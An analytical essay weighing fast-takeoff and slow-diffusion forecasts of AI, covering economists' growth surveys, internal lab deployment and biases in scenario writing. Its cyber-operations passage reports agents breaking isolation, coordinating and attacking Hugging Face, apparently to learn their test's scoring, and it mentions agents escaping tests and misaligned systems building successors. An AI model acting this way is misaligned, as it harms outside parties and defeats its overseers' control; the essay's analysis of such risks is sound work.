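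The last two columns address the second half of the master-driver test. Economists expect people to use AI for three times as many hours in 2030 under rapid progress as under slow progress, so they believe adoption depends partly on capability. They also expect workers to spend three quarters of their working hours without AI, even when it can do most tasks better than people. Unreliability can't explain this, because the scenario assumes reliable AI.

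They also cited other obstacles in their written explanations. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the study, lists long delays with earlier technologies, ageing populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy, chips and data centres. Some economists also doubted that a rich country could keep up double-digit growth, since none ever has.

Karger and colleagues compared the economists' 2.5% growth forecast with nine baseline forecasts for 2025 to 2029 from governments, international bodies and private firms. Eight were between 1.9% and 2.1%, and only the White House budget office's, at 2.8%, was higher. Each baseline is a single path, so it doesn't show how much of the growth depends on the pace of AI progress or on its adoption. The OECD has estimated that AI will add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth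 over ten years in the countries whose work is most exposed to it. That range is about as wide as the gap between the slow and rapid scenarios.

### Disagreement about AI or about the economy

Economists disagree widely about how a given level of AI would affect growth. In the rapid scenario, the middle half of them forecast growth between 2.9% and 4.5% for 2025 to 2029. That 1.6-point range is wider than the 1.3-point gap between the slow and rapid medians. For the late 2040s in the same scenario, the median economist gave an 80% range of 1% to 7%. AI specialists expected 5.3% growth in that period, while economists expected 3.5%.

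Karger and colleagues split the spread in the economists' forecasts for this decade into four parts.

| Source of the spread in growth forecasts | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth at a given level of AI | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth at a given level of AI | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which level AI will reach | 4.9% |
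| Disagreement between economists about which level AI will reach | 0.3% |

They conclude that economists disagree mainly about the effects of capable AI. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who argued in 2025 that people's growth forecasts differ mainly because they expect different levels of AI capability.

The low probability economists gave the rapid scenario explains only part of the result. Even if they had thought it as likely as the other two combined, and their forecasts for each scenario had stayed the same, uncertainty and disagreement about which scenario would happen would account for only about 8% of the spread.

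Other features of the survey matter more. The calculation treats the slow and moderate scenarios as one, which hides some disagreement about capability. The period from 2025 to 2029 also falls mostly before AI has to reach the levels described in the scenarios, so growth forecasts for those years can't show much about the effects of reaching them. The forecasts for the 2040s avoid that problem, but the scenarios stop at 2030, so two economists who both assume rapid progress until then may imagine very different AI in 2045. The survey would count that difference as disagreement about the economy.

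Some of the large share attributed to individual uncertainty has nothing to do with AI, since recessions and wars would make growth hard to forecast even if AI stopped improving. Economists' 80% range for growth this decade was already three percentage points wide before they were asked to assume rapid progress, and it widened to 4.3 points when they did.

The sample may also leave out the people who would disagree most about capability. Of the 4,866 experts invited, 147 finished the survey, which took about eight hours. Karger and colleagues accept that they may have missed the most extreme views in the industry, and that the historical data shown in the survey may have pulled forecasts towards past growth. If so, Cunningham could be right about the wider public debate, where some people expect superintelligence within a few years, while Karger's team is right about economists.

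A separate panel of experts, surveyed in February 2026, gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than the economists in the main study did, but its growth forecasts were much the same. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups contain different people, but it suggests that many experts could come to expect much faster AI progress and hardly change their forecasts for the economy.

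## Whether AI used inside a few organisations can transform the world

The economists in Karger's survey expected people to spend most of their working hours without AI even after it could outperform them at most tasks. Their forecasts describe an economy in which millions of firms each decide whether to use a new tool. But AI developers, governments and armed forces could use very capable systems without waiting for those firms, and slow adoption elsewhere may then matter much less. Whether the pace-first or diffusion-first account is right depends largely on how much these organisations could do alone.

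### The adopters that matter most

Scott Alexander, replying to Narayanan and Kapoor for the AI Futures Project, says his team's case for AI's importance rests mostly on adoption by the AI laboratories, the government (especially politicians and their staff) and the military. He expects other companies to adopt AI too.

AI labs can adopt AI quickly because they are lightly regulated, their staff are skilled at using it and they already work with their newest models. Alexander argues that they could automate their own research, reach extreme capabilities and then use their systems to tackle obstacles outside the labs, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. He concedes that industry is harder, particularly where firms would have to build robots and refit factories.

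Alexander's evidence about governments is thinner. He cites a survey in which 51% of government employees used AI daily or several times a week, but that doesn't show how far they rely on it for decisions. The US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI in the summer of 2025, whereas in *AI 2027* large contracts come only in late 2026. Alexander admits he doesn't know much about how the military uses the systems.

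In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain says it keeps Agent-2 to itself because the model is too dangerous to release, though it also wants to concentrate on its own research. Even Agent-3-mini, the weaker model that it later releases to the public, is better than the typical OpenBrain employee. In June 2027, OpenBrain uses less than a third of its computing power for research, with 6% running 250,000 copies of Agent-3 and 25% going to experiments. This research doesn't require any customer to use Agent-3.

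### How far ahead the private systems are

Real companies also use models before they release them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), by the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that companies will deploy their most advanced systems internally first. It gives GPT-4 as an early case, which OpenAI used for about six months before releasing it. The incentive to hold models back grows as they improve, because a model that speeds up research is worth more to its developer, and releasing it helps rivals catch up.

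In 2026, OpenAI announced several mathematical results from models that customers could not yet use. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* mentions a result from May that came from tests on an unreleased model. The ten advances, published in August, came from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra, which began to reach customers in September. On 8 September the company announced that another unreleased model had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. That model was still not public on 29 November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

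Twelve weeks of progress at the usual rate adds about three points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, less than the difference between Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The model's real lead could be larger or smaller, since nobody outside OpenAI can test it.

Companies can also release a model while holding back some of what it can do. In September OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level in its risk framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get full access. The version that most customers use refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. A chart of released models would include Astra, even though few people outside OpenAI can use the abilities behind its "Critical" rating.

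### What each use needs from outside

| Use | Customers | Physical experiments | Consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Only to help pay for chips | None, but it needs chips for computer experiments | The company's managers |
| Cyber operations | None | None | None from the target |
| Military planning | None | Exercises and weapons, if the plan needs anything new | Commanders and political leaders |
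| Mathematics | None | None | Mathematicians, before others rely on the results |
| Medicine | Patients and hospitals | Years of trials | Volunteers and regulators |
| Influence on officials | None | None | The officials concerned |

AI research comes closest to running without outsiders, because its experiments are computations and the company's own managers can approve them.

#### Cyber operations

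An attacker can use AI without selling it to anyone, and can use it against organisations that are reluctant to adopt it. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their cyber skills. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI was supposed to have isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, and they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test scored them.

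The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI concluded only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). OpenAI had the best access to the evidence, but for a week after the attack ended it did not know what its systems had done.

The political consequences outlasted the attack. OpenAI paused some of its training, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation in September. Hugging Face remained valuable, and Nvidia confirmed that month that it was buying the company for $12.93 billion. The incident is good evidence that AI can cause serious harm without any customer adopting it, but it provides little evidence about whether such harm could reshape an economy or bring down a government.

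Well-prepared targets can also resist cyberattacks. After China steals Agent-2 in *AI 2027*, American cyberattacks on DeepCent do no serious immediate damage, because China has moved 40% of its AI computing power to a site cut off from outside networks. A hospital or a payments company can't cut itself off like this. Restricting the strongest cyber tools keeps them from criminals but also from most defenders, who then depend on the few organisations that have them.

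#### Military planning

An AI system could compare war plans or search intelligence reports without any public adoption. Only a few people, who usually work in secret, would have to agree to use it. But a plan has no effect unless commanders trust it and their forces can carry it out, and any new weapon needs testing and factories. In *AI 2027*, the president wonders whether it is completely safe to connect AI to military command networks.

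Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their essay, so the diffusion-first account has no detailed answer on military use. There is little public evidence for the pace-first account either. A contract signed earlier than a scenario predicted shows that a defence ministry is interested, but it doesn't show that officers use the systems for anything important.

#### Mathematics

Mathematics is a good test of what a company can achieve by itself, because a proof needs no laboratory. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by its unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If each family answers one problem,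 the model produced something OpenAI considered worth publishing for about 9% of the problems.

The claims include a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important question in computer science about how hard it is to find even approximate answers to certain problems. Mathematicians have not confirmed the proof, and the independent advisory group that OpenAI consulted has not endorsed the findings.

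Checking the 722 manuscripts OpenAI released takes far longer than producing them. OpenAI withdrew three of them in less than 24 hours, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems* reported that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and affected two related papers. OpenAI also revised 14 others.

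By late November, about 42% of the main results had proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the manuscript's claim and decide whether the result matters. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some proofs may contain serious errors.

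If a specialist needs two weeks to check each family, one person would need about 14 years to check the whole release, and 100 specialists would need less than two months. The work is feasible, but only if mathematicians agree to do it, and the Association for Human Mathematics has asked its colleagues to stop collaborating with OpenAI.

The company also depends on outsiders' earlier work. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results from August used ideas from the recent literature without properly citing them. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's estimate that the computing needed to solve all ten would cost a customer only about $2,000.

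Most new theorems have little effect outside mathematics until someone finds a use for them, but code-breaking may be an exception. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) lists lattice cryptography, a basis for newer kinds of encryption, among the subjects in which Astra produced results. If an intelligence service's AI found a way to break a widely used code, the service could use the method without any mathematician's approval and would have every reason to keep it secret.

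#### Influence on officials

Influencing government requires the fewest people to use AI, since one adviser who follows a chatbot's suggestion can change a policy. In *AI 2027*, Agent-3 advises OpenBrain on managing its relationship with the government. But the company already has the president's support, and lobbying and fear of China could produce that support without AI.

Laboratory evidence that AI can out-argue trained debaters in writing makes this channel plausible, but it does not show that AI could persuade officials who have parties, donors and voters to consider. A persuaded official can still face opposition from others. In 2026, for example, the president wanted more data centres, but townships rejected them.

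### Rules that begin at release

Outsiders find it hard to tell how a company uses its own AI systems, partly because most legal duties begin when the company releases them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) explains why duties that begin at release are poorly suited to internal use. Developers may configure an internal system differently from the public version, give it privileged access to their own networks and use it for high-stakes work. If it can call on other AI systems, change the code they depend on and start training runs, no single check on its inputs or outputs will catch the combined risk.

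METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) makes a similar point about safety tests. Testing before sale suits cars and toys, which mainly endanger the people who buy them. A powerful AI model can endanger others before anyone buys it, because thieves could steal it, staff could misuse it or it could act in ways its developer didn't intend. The Hugging Face attack came from such a model before its release, too early for pre-release tests to have helped.

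California's SB 53 closes part of this gap by requiring the largest developers to report to the state on catastrophic risks from internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* recommends that companies extend their safety policies to internal systems and oversee who uses them and for what. The main risks it describes are a misaligned system working on its own successors and a small group gaining power unnoticed. Narayanan and Kapoor share some of this concern. In the joint Asterisk essay, both camps want information on capability trends, control methods and safety incidents to reach the public quickly, even if recursive self-improvement never happens.

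### Why ordinary work may matter more than research

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett reject the idea that AI will transform the economy mainly through research. American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year from 1988 to 2022, and they estimate that private and public research together contributed about 0.4 percentage points of that, or a fifth. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment, and the rest from sources such as better management and learning on the job.

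On these figures, American productivity growth would rise from 1.9% to 2.3% if AI doubled the contribution of all American research, and to 3.5% if AI made that contribution five times as large. The second increase would be very large, but it would require better research results in every industry, not only at AI companies. The United States also spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour. Erdil and Barnett conclude that a system able to do both kinds of work would be worth most in ordinary jobs.

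They also doubt that AI will automate research first. They judged that only six of 14 tasks medical scientists do require nothing beyond abstract reasoning, and only one of the five most important tasks is among those six. The others involve handling samples, using equipment or directing long studies. An AI that could do all of this could probably do most other jobs too. They therefore expect a "diffuse and salient" takeoff, in which automation disrupts many industries and everyone notices before growth explodes. The forum post *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* contrasts this with the common story of an intelligence explosion followed by an industrial one.

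This is a strong argument against expecting most economic gains to come from scientists in a data centre. It is weaker against *AI 2027*, because AI research, unlike medical research, runs its experiments on computers, and the developer keeps much of the benefit. Erdil and Barnett point out that most of the value of research usually goes to others. The order of events so far also doesn't fit Erdil and Barnett's forecast very well. AI leads about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development, by the company's own rating, while American workers use AI for about a twentieth of their hours. The two figures measure different things, but the gap between them is wide.

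Erdil and Barnett reply that a shortage of computing power would soon stop a loop confined to AI research. They cite an estimate that the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. Nobody has measured how well thinking and experiments substitute for each other in AI research, but if the elasticity there is no higher, the acceleration would fade before software became ten times as efficient. The developer would then need more chips, and AI could speed up chip production only if it spread through the chip industry and its suppliers.

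Even so, a nearly tenfold gain would let a developer run almost ten times as many copies of its best system on the same chips. That would be a great advantage in a cyber operation but would add very little to national output.

### Who pays for the chips

Developers also need outsiders' money. If OpenBrain's customers all left in March 2027, when Agent-3 arrives, the company would need about $30 billion to keep going for the nine months until superintelligence, even if its computing costs stayed at their 2026 level of $40 billion a year. Investors might lend that much to a company that seemed about to win, and a frightened government certainly could. Government contracts on the scale of those in 2025 would not be enough, since the $800 million that the Defense Department promised to four companies is about 2% of OpenBrain's yearly computing costs.

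Adoption therefore matters more before a takeoff than during a short one. Customers' payments help a developer build up its stock of chips, which it keeps if they stop paying. A two-year takeoff, which the scenario's authors now consider more likely, would cost at least $80 billion and be much harder to finance without customers. A slow loop would make the developer more dependent on the rest of the economy.

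### Drugs, factories and threats

Narayanan's objection about drug trials holds however well the research loop works. A company that discovered a hundred excellent drugs tomorrow would still need volunteers, hospitals and regulators, and the drugs would reach the public between 2036 and 2041, after the usual 10 to 15 years of trials. An AI system might choose better candidates, so fewer trials would fail, but it couldn't shorten a study that measures five-year survival.

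In his keynote for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan argues that recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence are distinct, and that none implies any of the others. He also rejects the idea that the first country to reach some milestone will collect the economic rewards. Evidence on adoption and on earlier technologies mostly supports him about the economic rewards.

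Military or political advantage doesn't depend on the same steps. A government that could disable a rival's communications would gain power over it even if no company in either country had reorganised its work. The advantage might not last, because the rival could repair its systems or build a similar AI, but a few weeks might be enough to win a concession or start a war. An accident involving a developer's own agents, like the one that affected Hugging Face, requires even less.

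Slow diffusion could make such a shift in power easier. An organisation that takes ten years to adopt AI for its defence is an easier target during those years, whether the attacker is a foreign government or an AI agent that has escaped from a test.

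## Why fast-progress stories spread, and what that does to judgement

A secret lead and an unprepared rival make a better plot than the gradual adoption of AI by insurers and hospitals, even if gradual adoption has more effect on what happens. People who learn about the future of AI mainly from stories may therefore expect fast progress for reasons that have little to do with how likely it is.

In *AI 2027*, one number, the progress multiplier, rises from chapter to chapter. Kokotajlo urges people to read the story on its website, where a dashboard updates the statistics as they scroll. Two companies and two governments do nearly everything that matters, events have dates, and the climax is a 6–4 vote. Some of this is deliberate simplification. *AI 2027* admits in its notes that it isn't at all confident about the type of contract the Defense Department signs with OpenBrain, and that it picked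 one to be concrete.

An accurate account of diffusion would have to cover thousands of organisations. One insurer might let AI settle small claims in 2028, and its competitors might do the same at various times over the next decade. Electrification transformed factories without anything like the committee's vote, because each owner decided separately whether to rebuild.

When the *AI 2027* team asked Narayanan and Kapoor what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would look much as it did in 2025. In their guide in *AI as Normal Technology*, they explain that they consider scenario forecasting meaningful only to people who already expect superintelligence. That may be a principled position, but it leaves people who do expect it to write most of the detailed stories.

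### Why detail makes a story seem likelier

Every detail added to a forecast makes it less likely to come true in full, because one more thing has to happen. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed that people often judge the more detailed forecast to be more likely. They asked 245 students in April 1982, and 115 participants at a forecasting congress that July, to estimate the chances of events in 1983. Each person saw either an outcome alone or the same outcome with a possible cause. The table gives the geometric mean of each group's estimates.

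| Outcome | Who judged it | Outcome alone | Cause added | Outcome with the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A North American flood that drowns over 1,000 people | Students | 2.2% | A California earthquake | 3.1% |
| A complete break in US–Soviet diplomatic relations | Forecasters | 0.14% | A Russian invasion of Poland | 0.47% |
| A 30% fall in American oil consumption | Forecasters | 0.22% | A dramatic rise in oil prices | 0.36% |

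Most of the congress participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. They still rated an invasion and a break in relations together more than three times as likely as the break alone. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people consider how likely the outcome would be if the cause occurred, and that this higher probability raises their estimate.

Another experiment supports this explanation. Of 115 students, 58% judged a randomly chosen man more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack at all. When the age and the heart attack belonged to two unrelated men, the error rate fell to 29%. Details mislead most when they seem to explain one another, as they do in a well-made story.

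The wording of the question also affects how often people make this error. When asked what percentage of men fitted each description, 65% of students made it, but only 25% did when asked how many of 100 men fitted. Some psychologists think part of this difference arises because "probable" has several meanings in ordinary speech, so a few of the errors may be misunderstandings. Readers of *AI 2027* can likewise ask in how many of 100 possible futures a company automates its research by the end of 2027, and then in how many of those China also steals a model. The second number can't be larger than the first.

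Tversky and Kahneman describe another bias relevant to the two accounts of AI, a tendency to favour an outcome that needs a series of likely steps over an equally probable one that can come about in many unlikely ways. They give the example of a careful plan, whose success is easier to picture than its failure. A takeoff resembles the plan's success, while slow change resembles its failure, because it could result from a shortage of chips, unreliable agents, liability law or many other causes, none of which seems especially likely alone.

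### Six steps at 80%

If a scenario has six independent steps, each with an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all six happen is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. A reader who found every step convincing could easily feel much more confident than that in the whole scenario.

The steps in a story about AI are rarely independent, so 26% may be too low. Suppose there is a two-thirds chance that AI research accelerates sharply, making each step 95% likely, and a one-third chance that it doesn't, leaving each step 50% likely. Each step is still 80% likely overall, but the chance of all six is now about 50%. If someone who calls a step 80% likely means its chance once the earlier steps have happened, the chance of all six is 26% again.

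A story's ending can also be likely even if the story itself is unlikely. If the story has a 26% chance and three other routes to the same ending have a 10% chance each, with no overlap between any of them, the ending has a 56% chance. Someone could rightly doubt that China will steal a model in February 2027 and still worry about losing control of AI.

### Probabilities that add up to too much

Splitting a question into scenarios can also distort judgement. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts for almost 20 years. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins's review of the resulting book, describes an exercise on whether Canada would break up. When Tetlock asked the simple question, the experts' probabilities added up to 1, as they should. When he split the outcomes into detailed scenarios involving elections, a referendum and the economy, the probabilities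 added up to 1.58 on average.

Open-minded experts, whom Tetlock calls foxes, did worst, with probabilities that totalled 2.09. They normally forecast better than "hedgehogs", who fit everything into one big idea. But when they had to shrink their numbers to add up to 1, they didn't return to their original forecasts, and their accuracy fell to the hedgehogs' level. LeCompte, in *Expert Political Judgment*, another review of the book, writes that imagining a scenario raised its perceived likelihood more for experts than for non-specialists, and more for scenarios of change than for the status quo. He says there is limited evidence that such exercises reduce accuracy.

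These results concern political experts thinking about elections and borders, so they may not fully carry over to AI. But they suggest a risk in reading scenario sets that come without probabilities, such as CFG's ten endings. A reader who finds each ending about 15% likely has assigned a total of 150%, before allowing for any future that CFG left out.

Long-range forecasts of energy demand and carbon emissions have had a related problem. Many rest on detailed storylines without probabilities, and past projections have been systematically overconfident. Critics of the method argue that it narrows people's sense of what could happen, because a vivid route to an outcome makes other routes harder to imagine. They would prefer projections designed for the needs of particular decision makers. Tversky and Kahneman think scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible,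 but they object to using them as the main way of judging how likely something is.

### Who writes, and which future they write

Even rational readers could be misled if the published stories are an unrepresentative sample. Suppose 20 of 100 forecasters expect a takeoff by 2030 and the other 80 don't. If half of the first group publish a story but only one in 20 of the second group do, there will be ten fast stories and four slow ones, so about 70% of the stories will describe a future that 20% of the forecasters expect.

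Existing scenarios are less lopsided than that, since the CFG, OECD and British government sets all include slower futures. But those are short sketches or sets meant for comparison, and few readers are likely to retell them. Lifland told AXRP that his team wrote *AI 2027* because they knew of no good scenario that tried to follow events all the way through. Someone who expects the next few years to resemble the last few has much less reason to write such a scenario.

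Writers also have to choose one of the futures they consider possible. The date in *AI 2027* was roughly its authors' mode, the year they considered most likely, and their medians were later. For example, if someone gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 15%, 2029 12%, 2030 10% and all later years together 43%, the mode is 2027 but the median is 2030. A story set in 2027 would then use the most likely year but still have an 80% chance of being too early.

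*Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander's announcement of the scenario on Astral Codex Ten, acknowledges that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. Other members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's mode and because changing it "would be annoying". Alexander suggested treating the story as an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning there is about a 20% chance of things going that fast or faster. The title conveys none of this, and it spreads more widely than the caveats.

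Publicity also affects which forecasts spread. Alexander went on a popular podcast with Kokotajlo partly because he hoped his own fame would draw attention to the forecast. He wrote that the scenario might make the team's timeline "feel plausible", or at least get people to argue about specifics. The psychological research suggests that a detailed story would make the timeline feel plausible whether or not it is. But specifics do help critics. In the discussion of *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a commenter who had helped with *AI 2027* claimed that the team made many of its choices so that the piece would be compelling only if its claims were true.

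Charts go through the same selection. Narayanan and Kapoor criticize a widely shared chart that shows ChatGPT reaching 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than Instagram, Netflix or Spotify. The comparison is uneven because Netflix required a subscription, Spotify was invitation-only at first, and social networks are of little use until other people join. The chart also stopped after two months, and a year later ChatGPT had apparently grown only to 200 million.

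### The argument over the timeline model

*AI 2027* came with forecasting models as well as a story, and Alexander presented this research as one of its advantages over earlier scenarios. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025), a computational physicist who claims no expertise in AI, examined the assumptions and roughly 300 lines of code behind the scenario's estimates of when AI will outperform the best human coders.

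Much of the critique concerns a curve in which AI's time horizon doubles faster and faster. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. The horizon then becomes infinite after 40 months, whether it starts at 15 seconds or 15 minutes. With a steady four-month doubling, it would grow about a thousandfold in the same period. The choice of curve can therefore matter more to the forecast than how capable AI is today. In *The practical value of flawed models*, a blogger reports having already set the probability of this kind of growth to about zero when experimenting with the code, because it looked suspicious.

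In its *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, the AI Futures Project disagreed with most of the criticisms and denied that the model was bad, but admitted important limitations and a few outright errors. Fixing the problems that titotal and another critic had found moved the median date in one version of the model from August 2027 to November 2029. The team called this a substantial change, though it still left a significant chance of earlier dates.

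The team also argued that a flawed model combined with intuition is better than intuition alone, and compared its work to war games about Taiwan, which prepare people for a conflict nobody can predict precisely. This is a good defence of publishing the model but a weaker defence of the date, because a war game can be useful without the right year, while someone deciding whether to change careers needs it. People basing decisions about their lives on such models bothered titotal most.

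Errors in the detailed models affect the story itself less than it seems, because the team first set the date using Kokotajlo's median at the time. That median rested on general arguments and a crude early version of one model, and the team developed the detailed models alongside the story. The errors don't remove the original reasons for the date, but readers who trusted it because there was a model behind it gave the model too much credit.

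### What the 2021 forecast got right

Many readers trusted *AI 2027* because of Kokotajlo's blog post "What 2026 Looks Like", published in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He meant to extend the forecast to AGI but, by his own account, "chickened out" and stopped at 2026.

The technical record of Kokotajlo's post is impressive. The notes to *AI 2027* credit it with foreseeing chatbots, step-by-step reasoning models, greater use of computing power when models answer questions, and $100 million training runs. His own team wrote those notes, but Narayanan and Kapoor agree that he was right about the technology.

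Alexander lists three errors Kokotajlo made. Kokotajlo expected American restrictions on chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI beating people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened earlier, in late 2022. He also predicted a wave of AI propaganda that never came.

Narayanan and Kapoor say he was mostly wrong about society, but he did foresee sweeping export controls, which were a political decision. His record still fits their argument that technology is easier to predict than its effects on society. They point out that chatbot companions and the harm caused by flattering chatbots surprised most observers, while the election manipulation that many people predicted hasn't materialised. Much of the plot of *AI 2027* is political, so the 2021 post is weak support for the theft, secrecy and votes it describes.

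Selection also affects which forecasts people remember. They remember the 2021 forecast because it did well, and it helped Kokotajlo get a job at OpenAI and an audience for the sequel. People whose bold forecasts that year were wrong have no such audience. Luck can't easily explain so many specific hits, but it probably explains some of them, so the next forecast is likely to do less well.

### A crisis caused by fast adoption

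A story about AI diffusion can also spread quickly if the diffusion it describes is fast. In February 2026, the investment research firm Citrini Research published a scenario of an economic crisis in 2028, and it went viral. In the scenario, companies replace office workers with AI, the workers spend less, and businesses with falling sales cut costs by using even more AI. The trading firm Citadel Securities published a response arguing that firms would adopt AI much more gradually.

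The scenario doesn't require superintelligence, but it does require thousands of firms to reorganise at about the same time, the step Narayanan and Kapoor consider slowest. The spiral gives the story one rising variable and a climax, much as the multiplier does in *AI 2027*, and it hides how many separate decisions each turn requires.

Americans' use of AI at work grew only slowly in the year to August 2026, which so far supports Citadel Securities' view. For a crisis to happen in 2028, that use would have to accelerate very sharply. This isn't impossible, because agents can do work that surveys of hours miss, but a reader should ask for evidence of it before accepting the rest of the scenario.

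### The comfort of expecting normality

Stories of slow change can also find an audience. The blogger oliviahelens thinks "AI as Normal Technology" is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and admits to sharing the wish. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote it, called it the most influential thing either of them had done, and three opinion pieces in the *New York Times* discussed it in depth within a month.

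People also tend to judge what is possible by the largest change they have seen. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won. In 1996 he predicted that Garry Kasparov would beat IBM's Deep Blue 6–0. Kasparov won 4–2 and lost the rematch the next year. Levy had been right for so long that he became overconfident, and the same could happen to people who have correctly dismissed AI hype for a decade.

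Narayanan and Kapoor noticed that interest in their essay surged after GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025. They found this strange because their argument doesn't depend on capabilities stalling, and they added that a breakthrough shouldn't make anyone doubt it either. This is consistent, but it is also comfortable to hold a view that no new model can weaken. Their predictions about forecasting and persuasion are valuable because AI systems' performance could prove them wrong.

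Experts have often underestimated AI's technical progress. In its notes, *AI 2027* cites two analyses of the past decade that found this, but describes both as limited. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute said that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. By March, Ajeya Cotra thought her January forecast of time horizons was far too low. Forecasters have also overestimated progress, expecting a higher SWE-bench score for the end of 2025 than AI achieved.

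In politics and economics, Tetlock found the opposite bias. Forecasters gave too much probability to change, and experts did so more than non-specialists. Simple rules that projected the recent past forward beat the experts. Applied to AI, such a rule gives a different answer for each account, because benchmark scores have risen rapidly while the hours people spend using AI at work have grown slowly. If both trends continue, models will be much more capable in a few years, and workplaces will have changed far less. The rule can't predict when a trend will break, though, and a working research feedback loop would break both.
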